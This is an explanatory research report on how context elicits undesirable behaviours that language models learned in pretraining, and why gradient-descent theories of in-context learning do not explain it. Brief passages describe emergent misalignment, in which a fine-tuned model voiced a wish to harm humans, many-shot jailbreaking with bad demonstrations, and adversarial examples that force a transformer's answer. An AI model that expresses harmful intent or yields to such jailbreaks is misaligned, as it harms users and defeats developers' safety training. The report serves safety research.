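# Undesirable behaviours learned in pretraining and elicited by context: the limits of in-context learning theory

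## What does a language model bring from pretraining to a prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers train the model in two broad phases. In pretraining, by far the larger phase, the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) start at random values, and an optimiser adjusts them until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further to turn this predictor into an assistant.

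Human text contains a good deal of insult, deceit and malice, and a language model learns to continue such text in pretraining. A prompt can later elicit the same behaviour from the trained assistant without changing its weights.

### Predicting bad text

The pretraining objective fits on one line. For a document made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the optimiser raises

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

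which is, in slightly different notation, how Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write it. Each token costs the model something, and the cost grows as the probability that the model gave it shrinks: about 0.69 for a token rated at 50%, about 4.6 for one rated at 1%. Nothing in the sum refers to whether the document is true or kind. If people in a forum thread are abusing one another, the next post is probably abusive too, and a model that puts most of its probability on a polite apology pays for the error. The same goes for a villain's next line in a novel, the next paragraph of a pitch for a fake cure, and the next function in a source file full of bugs.

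To predict text well, a model also needs some representation of whatever produced it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives two examples. The first is a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue reliably only if it has learned multiplication. The second is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To produce that continuation, the model has to track what each character wants and what Linda does not know. A later section covers such models of characters, or personas.

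In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), researchers classified 3 million web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from two cleaned datasets, C4 and FineWeb. They rated 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, 3.9% of FineWeb's and 2.11% of C4's, so keyword filters had evidently removed only part of the toxic text. Stricter filtering also has limits. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that harm often depends on context, and that a corpus with no mention of slavery or genocide would misrepresent history.

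A base model is still not abusive in general. Korbak and colleagues pretrained a small model (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens of mixed text and drew 4,096 samples from it without any prompt. A toxicity classifier gave the samples an average score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pretraining objective rewards the model for predicting whatever text is likely in context, whether that is abuse or a recipe. Code is perhaps the clearest example, since Korbak and colleagues note that a model tends to continue low-quality code with more low-quality code even when the user wants good code.

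### What post-training adds

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a recent open model, which followed a typical sequence. The model first went through pretraining and a shorter "mid-training" on selected data. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce about 2.9 million example responses. Preference optimisation then used 150,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one. Finally, reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

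Post-training uses a very small share of a language model's training tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of open models, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training, which is about 0.7% of the total. Token counts are a poor measure of influence, though, because post-training data, unlike most pretraining data, bears directly on how the assistant should answer.

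Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. Anwar and colleagues review several studies that describe it as a thin wrapper around abilities learned in pretraining. One of these found that fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of only a small fraction of tokens, mainly those related to style and safety disclaimers, and mainly early in the text. Another study in the same review found that fine-tuning sometimes adds new capabilities. This evidence dates from 2023 and early 2024, and post-training has become more extensive since. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats whether post-training also gives a model goals of its own as an open question in a summary of its *persona selection model*.

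Context can have some of the same effects as fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant in a base model's prompt. The model then continued new conversations in the same manner, acting as a rudimentary assistant without any fine-tuning. This raises the question of how sample conversations showing bad behaviour would affect a model already fine-tuned as an assistant.

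### Learning, selecting and instructing

The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation, documents and examples. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the context while the weights stay fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into wide use with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the best-known example from that paper, a prompt that opens with "Translate English to French:", gives the pair "sea otter => loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese =>". The model should continue with "fromage".

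A demonstration, or shot, is an input together with its response, like the otter pair. Brown and colleagues called a prompt with only the opening line zero-shot, one with a single pair one-shot, and one with more pairs few-shot. Few-shot prompts usually had 10 to 100 pairs, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens. Many later researchers used "in-context learning" only for learning from demonstrations. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that the term should also cover instructions, role prompts and anything else in the context that improves prediction. The wider definition suits this report better, because all of these can lead to bad behaviour.

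Under that one name sit at least three different effects.

A model can *learn* a new mapping from its context. Suppose a prompt labels descriptions of dogs "7" and descriptions of cats "3". Nothing in pretraining links dogs to 7, so the model can get the right label for the next description only from the examples in the prompt.

A context can *select* a behaviour that the model already has. The otter pair indicated which of the model's many abilities to apply, in this case translation into French. A model that had not already learned French could not have produced "fromage" from that one example.

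And a context can *instruct*, by describing the task in words, as the opening line of the translation prompt does.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from its demonstrations or recognising tasks it already knew. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported evidence supporting recognition in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models. If wrong labels work almost as well as right ones, the model cannot be learning the task from the labels. Accuracy depended instead on whether the demonstrations showed the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

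Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, then separated the two effects on 16 classification datasets, using models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, only recognition can help, and accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. In another condition, they removed the task description and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to learn the mapping from the pairs. Small models did poorly in this condition, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they had with ordinary labels.

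Early experiments with flipped labels, where "positive" marks the negative reviews, gave similar results. Small models mostly ignored the flip and large ones followed it, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory. That size threshold did not hold in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), where every model tested learned flipped labels, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters.

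Both effects are real, and they operate together when the labels are correct. But the distinction between them is less clear than the experiments suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which seems to learn a new mapping may be matching it to a more abstract pattern from pretraining, which would still be selection. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, propose a stricter test: learning has occurred only if the model fits data from a function outside the class it met in pretraining. This test works for synthetic tasks, but it is hard to apply to a model pretrained on much of the web, because hardly anyone could say which functions that pretraining left out.

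Language models seem to process instructions partly separately from demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*) gave models the same tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through either demonstrations or instructions. For each form, they identified the 20 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the task. The two sets shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Davidson and colleagues add that demonstrations work in base models, whereas following instructions requires post-training. Lampinen and colleagues draw this distinction less sharply, since base models follow instructions to some degree. The gap may be narrowing, as Instella-MoE's pretraining mixture already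 includes data in an instruction-and-answer style. If models do process the two forms partly separately, training a model to refuse harmful instructions might be less effective against harmful demonstrations.

Some effects of context fit none of the three descriptions well. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight short animal descriptions, each labelled with one of five nonsense words, followed by an unlabelled description of a dog. The models put 42–67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This seems to be weaker evidence than Liu suggests against the view that models infer a hidden task from the prompt, since a person who had just seen eight animals with nonsense labels would not expect "dog" for the ninth either. But the models drew heavily on the labels in the prompt even though they had no rule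 to learn and no familiar task to select. Plain copying of this kind may also explain some cases where a model follows bad examples.

### Which behaviours count

An undesirable behaviour learned in pretraining is a pattern of output that the developer does not want and that the base model produces in some contexts because its training text contained it. Examples include insulting replies, confident falsehoods and a villain's threats. This definition follows Anwar and colleagues in using the developer's intent as the standard, not the user's. To elicit such a behaviour is to bring it out by context alone.

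Behaviour that developers or attackers introduce by later fine-tuning is not direct evidence of what a prompt can do, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then expressed a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning mainly raised the probability of malicious characters that the model had learned to write in pretraining. If they are right, this behaviour also originates in pretraining, but is triggered by fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

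Lack of skill is a separate cause of errors. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and have written an ignorant character, or the author may be wrong. Changing the context can help distinguish these cases. If a model writes sound code after a prompt with sound code and buggy code after one with buggy code, it has the skill and is matching its context. If it writes buggy code after either prompt, it probably lacks the skill. Anwar and colleagues warn that a benchmark score alone does not show whether a model lacks a skill or is matching its context.

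### Odds and log-odds

Later sections discuss how much each bad example in a prompt adds, and they use log-odds because probability is a clumsy scale for this. If an event has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Less likely events have negative log-odds.

Suppose that one online thread in a hundred is hostile, the rest are civil, and an insulting post is five times as probable in a hostile thread as in a civil one. The prior odds that a thread is hostile, meaning the odds before we read any of its posts, are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, each insulting post multiplies these odds by five, provided that posts are independent of one another within each kind of thread. Each insulting post therefore adds $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ to the log odds.

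| Insulting posts read | Odds that the thread is hostile | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | −4.60 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5 : 99 | −2.99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 25 : 99 | −1.38 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 125 : 99 | 0.23 | 55.8% |
| 4 | 625 : 99 | 1.84 | 86.3% |

Each insulting post raises the log-odds by the same amount, but the probability rises unevenly, by about 4 points after the first post and about 36 after the third. A graph of the probability would therefore seem to show a sudden switch, even though the evidence accumulated evenly. The number of posts needed also depends on the starting point. If only one thread in ten thousand were hostile, the log-odds would start at −9.21, and with steps of the same size it would take six insulting posts instead of three to make hostility more likely than not.

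The same scale works for a model's probability of misbehaving after a given context. Using it does not assume that the model reasons by Bayes' rule, which is one of the theories in dispute. The best-developed mathematics of in-context learning describes small transformers that researchers train from scratch on tasks such as linear regression, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that findings from so simple a setting carry over to real language models. Other accounts treat the prompt as evidence about which learned behaviour fits, or about what sort of character is speaking. Which of these theories predicts when and how strongly a context will bring out bad behaviour, and explains why?

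## What has been proved about transformers trained from scratch on simple tasks?

Theorists train small transformers from random weights on tasks they generate themselves, because nobody knows exactly which tasks appear in a language model's pretraining data. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, are built around layers of attention heads. The results of this work are precise, and several are theorems, but they cover only arithmetic tasks.

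### The standard model

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the set-up that most later papers share. To make one task, a program draws a weight vector $w$ at random from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, here in several dimensions). This vector defines the task and is separate from the weights of the network. The program then draws some inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ in the same way and labels each one with the dot product $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. Finally it draws one more input, the query $x_q$, and leaves it unlabelled. The prompt is

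$$x_1, y_1, \; x_2, y_2, \; \dots, \; x_k, y_k, \; x_q$$

and the right answer is $w \cdot x_q$. The transformer never sees $w$ and has to work out the answer from the pairs. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its answers, and every prompt comes from a newly drawn $w$.

Garg and colleagues trained a network of the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, on vectors with 20 entries. Training ran for 500,000 steps and included no text. They then froze the weights and tested the network on new tasks. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The usual statistical method for this problem, ordinary least squares, picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples. It is exact from 20 examples on, since 20 equations determine 20 unknowns.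 The transformer came close to least squares at every prompt length.

Memorisation cannot explain this. The network was trained on about 32 million weight vectors, and using the best of those for each new task would have given an error of around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct vectors, and it did about as well, although using the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

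Mao and colleagues point out that training transformers from scratch on simple tasks optimises the in-context task directly, while a language model trains on ordinary next-token prediction. They add that most such studies use transformers with fewer than six layers.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The clearest result about what the trained network computes is for a single layer of simplified attention. The layer runs gradient descent, the same procedure used to train networks, on the examples in the prompt.

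Take $N$ examples and measure how badly a candidate $w$ fits them by

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent moves $w$ a little in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest. With a step size, or learning rate, $\eta$, one step from $w_0$ gives

$$w_1 = w_0 + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\, x_i .$$

If the starting point is $w_0 = 0$, this reduces to $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the query is

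$$\hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

So the prediction is a sum of the labels in the prompt, each weighted by how well its input lines up with the query. Attention also computes weighted sums. Each position produces a key and a value, and the position gathering information produces a query vector. The dot product of that query vector with each key sets how much of the corresponding value to take. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out softmax, which makes the mathematics tractable.

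von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down matrices that make the two sums identical. For a start from zero, and with their signs simplified, the construction goes as follows:

1. Store each example as one token $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query as $(x_q, 0)$, with an empty slot for its label.
2. Choose the key and query matrices so that they copy the input part of a token and drop the label. The score between example $i$ and the query is then $x_i \cdot x_q$.
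3. Choose the value matrix so that it copies only the label $y_i$.
4. Multiply the result by $\eta/N$ and add it to the query's empty slot, which now holds $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x_q)$.

That is the prediction after one step of gradient descent. The network's own weights have not changed, and no position has to hold $w_1$ explicitly.

Here is a small case with one-dimensional inputs. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and the learning rate is 0.4. Starting from $w = 0$, one step gives

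$$w = \frac{0.4}{2}\,(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 2,$$

so the answer is $2 \times 3 = 6$. The attention layer gets there by another route. Its scores are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, the labels weighted by these scores add up to $2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6 = 30$, and $30 \times 0.2 = 6$.

If the second label is changed from 4 to −4, the same step gives $w = 0.2 \times (2 - 8) = -1.2$ and the answer −3.6. The rule "multiply by −1.2" need not have appeared in training. The layer's answer depends only on the numbers in the prompt and a general procedure for fitting them, so the changed label does not select a stored behaviour.

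### Does training find this solution?

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that an optimiser would find them. Around the same time, Akyürek and colleagues published a more elaborate construction that uses several layers per step. Von Oswald and colleagues remark that nobody knew whether training arrives at it.

They tested their own construction by training a single layer of linear attention on tasks with ten-dimensional inputs and ten examples each. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched those of the construction, and a network that used the average of the two sets of weights did as well as either. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer's errors grew in the same way as those of gradient descent.

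A proof followed from Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. Suppose that the task vectors come from a standard Gaussian, the inputs from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$ (which records how much the inputs vary in each direction), and that each training prompt has $N$ examples. Suppose also that there are infinitely many training tasks and that the optimiser takes infinitely small steps. Training then converges to a global minimum, meaning that no other setting of the layer's weights has a lower expected error. Given a new prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer predicts

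$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_j \,\big(x_j \cdot \Gamma^{-1} x_q\big), \qquad \text{where } \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\, I}{N} .$$

This is again one gradient step from zero, except that the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ replaces the single learning rate. Such a step is called preconditioned, and it can move further in some directions than in others. In one dimension, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is a number. A layer trained on two-example prompts whose inputs have variance 1.25 would have $\Gamma = 2.5$, so $\Gamma^{-1} = 0.4$, which is the learning rate in the worked example.

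The theorem depends on how the weights start. Zhang and colleagues set all but one part of each of the layer's two matrices to zero. In one matrix, the entry that passes on the labels starts at a sufficiently small positive number $\sigma$. In the other, the block that compares inputs starts at $\sigma$ times a random matrix of the form $MM^\top$, scaled to a fixed size (here $M$ is a matrix of random numbers, not the number of examples). This start is tailored to the proof because it keeps the two parts of the layer in balance throughout training, whereas an ordinary network starts with random numbers everywhere. Zhang and colleagues left convergence from other random starts open, although the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues suggest that small random weights usually reach the same solution.

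The trained layer is also less flexible than "learns linear regression" suggests. It can handle noisy labels, any $w$, and even labels that no linear rule fits, in which case it approaches the best linear fit. But $\Gamma$ is fixed once training ends. With 20-dimensional standard inputs and 40 examples per training prompt, the formula gives a learning rate of 40/61, so even with unlimited examples at test time, the layer's answer would settle at about 66% of the right value. Zhang and colleagues show that this remaining error shrinks as $1/N^2$ when the training prompts get longer, but that longer test prompts cannot remove it.

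A change in the distribution of inputs causes larger errors. If the layer with rate 0.4 is given the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule as before, it computes $w = 0.2 \times (2 + 18) = 4$ and answers 12 for the query 3. This is twice the right value, because the rate is too high for inputs this spread out. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single linear layer remains vulnerable to such changes even after training on many input distributions. Larger transformers with softmax did better in their experiments.

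Later papers have extended the convergence results to further cases. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) proves that one layer of linear attention converges on a task of recalling items from the prompt, and that the trained model also works for output tokens it never saw in training. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) obtains global convergence with softmax by using preconditioning. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a weaker result for learning from rewards, which covers only linear attention and requires the weights to start near the optimum. Proofs about trained networks are therefore still limited to particular architectures and starting weights, while claims about what a transformer *could* compute are much more general. For example, *On the Robustness of Transformers against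 Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) shows that a transformer with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ preconditioned gradient steps from any starting vector.

### Gradient descent, least squares or something faster?

A full-sized transformer does more than one plain step of gradient descent. Garg and colleagues compared theirs with a method that averages $y_i x_i$ over the examples and takes the dot product with the query. This method is equivalent to one gradient step from zero at a rate of 1, and its errors were far larger than the transformer's. *Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) lists several papers which argue that networks of the GPT-2 design learn ordinary least squares. It also proves that a single altered example can force a one-layer linear transformer to give any answer.

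Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained linear attention networks with two and five layers also do better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent, respectively. A variant of gradient descent that they call GD++ closely matched the networks. Along with each step, GD++ replaces every input $x_j$ by $(I - \gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which evens them out and lets gradient descent converge faster.

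*The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites other research that found a transformer's progress from layer to layer looks more like Newton's method than gradient descent. Newton's method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and needs far fewer steps to reach high accuracy.

These positions differ less than they seem to. GD++ already makes some use of curvature, and gradient descent from zero reaches the least-squares answer anyway, given enough steps at a suitable rate. The worked example cannot distinguish the methods, because with inputs 1 and 2, a rate of 0.4 happens to give the least-squares solution in one step for both versions of the second label. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to look at intermediate layers or at prompts where the methods give different answers. Which method a transformer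 uses hardly matters for eliciting bad behaviour, because all three compute the answer by fitting the examples.

Work from 2025 has moved the gradient-descent account closer to real transformers. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studies classification, where the network chooses from a fixed set of labels, as a language model does with tokens. It shows that a softmax layer can carry out one step of *kernel* gradient descent, in which each example adds weight to its own label and the amount falls off quickly with the example's distance from the query. The learning rate also adapts to the prompt and is smaller when many examples lie near the query. The trained layers behaved like this construction, and softmax did better than linear attention on the harder tasks. *Learning without training* (2025) describes the effect of a context as an implicit change to the network's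 weights. In a simplified setting, this change is exactly one gradient step on all the examples. The paper presents the result as an existence proof, so it leaves open what trained networks do.

### What do the training tasks leave in the weights?

In the studies described so far, the training tasks were too varied for the network to rely on any one of them. Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks in pretraining. According to the summary by Mao and colleagues, a transformer trained on a small set of weight vectors behaved like an optimal Bayesian estimator for that set, inferring which of the vectors had probably produced the examples and answering accordingly. With a large enough set, it behaved like least squares and could fit vectors absent from its training.

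Suppose the network in the worked example had trained on just two rules, $w = 2$ and $w = -1$, with some noise in the labels. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), it picks the first rule and answers 6, like the general method. With the second label changed to −4, neither rule fits. The squared errors add up to 64 for $w = 2$ and to 13 for $w = -1$. If the noise has variance 1 and the rules were equally common in training, the log-odds in favour of $w = -1$ are $(64 - 13)/2 = 25.5$, so the network answers almost exactly −3. The general method answers −3.6, which this network could not do for any prompt, since its answers to the query 3 always lie between −3 and 6.

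A transformer trained on few tasks therefore has stored behaviours, and its prompt selects among them. This part of the theory is the closest to the elicitation of learned behaviour, and it connects the regression results to the Bayesian accounts of language models covered in a later section. The number of training tasks a transformer needs to go beyond selecting among stored behaviours seems to depend on the setting. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 vectors were enough in 20 dimensions, and theoretical work in Mao and colleagues' survey suggests that the required number need not grow with the dimension. A web-scale corpus contains a huge variety of tasks, but also some patterns that recur millions of times, so these results do not settle whether a language model selects among stored behaviours or goes beyond them. It could well do both, depending on the prompt.

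A transformer trained on a large variety of tasks can still have a default answer stored in its weights. The standard model draws $w$ from a distribution centred on zero, so without examples the best answer to every query is 0. Dragutinović and colleagues note that starting gradient descent from zero amounts to having no prior knowledge of the classes. Xie and colleagues studied task vectors that cluster around a nonzero average $w_\star$, as they would if the pretraining tasks had something in common.

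The "initialization" in their title is easy to misread. It means the starting guess for the query's answer, the number in the query's label slot before attention adds anything to it. It does not mean the random weights from which training begins. In the usual construction this guess is 0. Xie and colleagues prove that with an average other than zero, a layer of linear attention cannot in general reproduce one gradient step from that average, no matter how many attention heads it has. In their experiments with ten-dimensional inputs, extra heads stopped helping at about eleven, and the remaining gap grew in proportion to the squared length of $w_\star$. The gap closed once they let the layer learn a starting guess of the form $w \cdot x_q$. (A rough guess in the prompt also reduced the errors of two real language models on a sentence-similarity task.)

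A model with a learned starting guess begins from what its training tasks had in common and corrects it using the examples. How much of this default remains depends on the size of the step. At a rate of 0.2, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) move one model from $w = 0$ to $w = 1$ and another from $w = 1$ to $w = 1.5$, so for an input of 3 they answer 3 and 4.5. At a rate of 0.4, both answer 6, and the default no longer has any effect. But a default of this kind is only a number, or at most one linear rule, which is much less than a set of behaviours from which a prompt could select.

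### Does the ability last?

Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can appear during training and then fade. In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues traced the cause in a two-layer transformer. The task was to label images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt contained two labelled images and an unlabelled third image from the same class as one of them. Each class kept its label throughout training, so the network could answer correctly either by copying the label from the matching image in the prompt or by using the label it had memorised during training.

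To test whether the network used the prompt or its memory, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in test prompts. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, following the prompt. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the two strategies coexisted, and after that the network gave the label it had memorised. The strategy that replaced in-context learning still depended on the prompt, because the network had stored which label goes with which image but could use this knowledge only when the correct label appeared in the context. Accuracy was 98.7% when that label was present, even next to the wrong image, and barely better than chance when it was missing.

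The second layer stayed almost the same during the switch: it located the right label and copied it to the output. The first layer's attention heads initially passed information from each image to the label after it, so that the second layer could find the label of the matching image. Later they attended mostly to their own position, and the second layer used stored associations instead. The shared second layer explains why in-context learning appeared even though training ended up favouring the other strategy. The slow growth of that strategy helped in-context learning form quickly.

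In-context learning does not always fade with longer training. When Singh and colleagues put the same image in the prompt and the query, instead of two images from one class, training no longer favoured memorisation in the long run and in-context learning persisted. Fading also requires a fixed answer that the network can memorise. The standard regression model has none, because every prompt comes with a new $w$, so presumably nothing could displace the general method however long training continues.

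## Why do these results not cover behaviour a model already has?

The regression results explain how a transformer can fit the examples in its prompt. They leave open why a polite assistant might turn abusive after a certain prompt, and a short argument suggests that they have to leave it open:

1. The synthetic training data contain no undesirable behaviour.
2. No post-training stage suppresses one.
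3. The training objective rewards in-context learning directly, whereas a language model learns to predict ordinary text.
4. The network outputs a number, which is not conduct.
5. These networks therefore contain no undesirable behaviour to elicit.

The conclusion is correct for the networks in question, but the reasons for it are of uneven strength.

### Testing the steps

The claim about training data is true of the standard model, but the mathematics does not require it. The two-rule network from the previous section already stores two behaviours, and a theorist could label either one undesirable. Bad behaviour is therefore absent because of the training sets that theorists have chosen.

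Post-training is a more serious omission. A deployed assistant can still write abusive text, but post-training has made this rare. A regression network usually goes through only one stage of training, so what it has learned to do is also what it does by default. Post-training may also change in-context learning itself, an effect that a theory with one training stage cannot describe. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses) made models rely more on the usual meanings of labels when demonstrations contradicted those meanings.

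Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to the training objective. They argue that a network trained only on sequences of input–label pairs learns to rely on that structure, and that it is misleading to call both this network's behaviour and that of language models "in-context learning". The web pages that language models train on rarely look like lists of labelled examples.

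But web pages do contain looser versions of such lists. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". They identified these pairs by training a language model for one gradient step on earlier phrases and measuring whether a later one became easier to predict. They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued pretraining GPT-2 models on the damaged text. Accuracy on in-context tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew", fell by 51% relative to models trained on intact text. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it by only 2%. The random replacements may have actively trained the models to ignore earlier examples, so the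 51% could overstate how much of the ability originally came from these structures. Still, ordinary text evidently trains in-context learning to some extent, and the difference between the two objectives is one of degree.

The point that these networks output numbers is the weakest. A language model also outputs a list of numbers, one probability per token, and Dragutinović and colleagues' theory covers networks that choose from a fixed set of labels. The proof would be the same if one of those labels were an insult. The more important difference is that a regression network gives a single answer to a single query, while a language model produces a series of connected outputs. An abusive reply contains many tokens that fit one kind of speaker, and a model that has begun such a reply is likely to continue in the same way.

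### The starting weights are not the problem

The theory does not cover what pretraining puts into a language model's weights. Language models start from random weights, as the transformers in the theory do, so the difference comes from training. Suppose two identical transformers start with the same random weights, and one trains on regression tasks while the other trains on the web. Only the one trained on the web can later write an insult. The special starting weights in Zhang and colleagues' proof are a real limitation, but relaxing them would only extend the proof to more regression networks.

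The theory does not explain how a prompt brings out a behaviour that a model learned in pretraining and that later training made rare. It could still be right about other effects of the same prompt, such as how much influence each demonstration has.

### How researchers have described the gap

Anwar and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation for in-context learning. The first is that the model matches the prompt to patterns from its training data. The second is that training has produced an optimiser inside the network, which they call mesa-optimisation, and the gradient-descent results are of this kind. They consider both incomplete. Explanations based on pattern-matching mostly cover demonstrations, leaving out feedback during an interaction, for instance, and struggle to explain how a model could learn a new task. The evidence for mesa-optimisation comes from simple supervised tasks,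 and Anwar and colleagues think it is unclear whether training on language produces it at all.

Their discussion ends with several research questions, including which abstract settings would resemble language modelling more closely and still be simple enough to analyse. Another is how each part of pretraining and fine-tuning affects in-context learning, and whether developers could use this knowledge to adjust its strength. They raise these questions for the sake of safety, because it is hard to predict when a context will get past a model's safeguards if nobody understands in-context learning.

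*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists many-shot jailbreaking among the failures that theory has yet to explain. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, and the many-shot kind uses a long series of bad demonstrations. AISI dismisses most current explanations as "post-hoc stories" and wants quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures. It also wants the simplest toy settings in which such a failure is the most probable way for a model to generalise. Finally, AISI asks how many malicious demonstrations it takes to force a given error rate in a GPT-style model, and says it knows of no prior work on this question.

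A related problem in the agenda, "eliciting bad contexts", is whether an AI system contains enough information for researchers to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously. If it does, developers could use those contexts to make training more like deployment. AISI asks whether constructing them is possible in a nontrivial way even in a simplified model.

### Tests on models pretrained on text

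Two early experiments examined how closely real language models behave like the learners in the theory. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that *some* setting of a transformer's weights carries out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Shen and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that the weights produced by pretraining on text do so for any well-defined task.

Shen and colleagues tested the claim about pretrained weights on LLaMA-7B, a base model. If in-context learning and gradient descent were the same algorithm, changing the order of the examples would affect both in the same way. Ordinary gradient descent averages over the examples in a batch, so their order makes no difference. They took eight demonstrations from a dataset of news topics, arranged them in ten different orders, and measured how much the model's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied significantly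 more than after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning used variants of gradient descent that are somewhat sensitive to order. This rules out exact equivalence, but is compatible with a procedure that fits the examples and gives some positions more weight than others.

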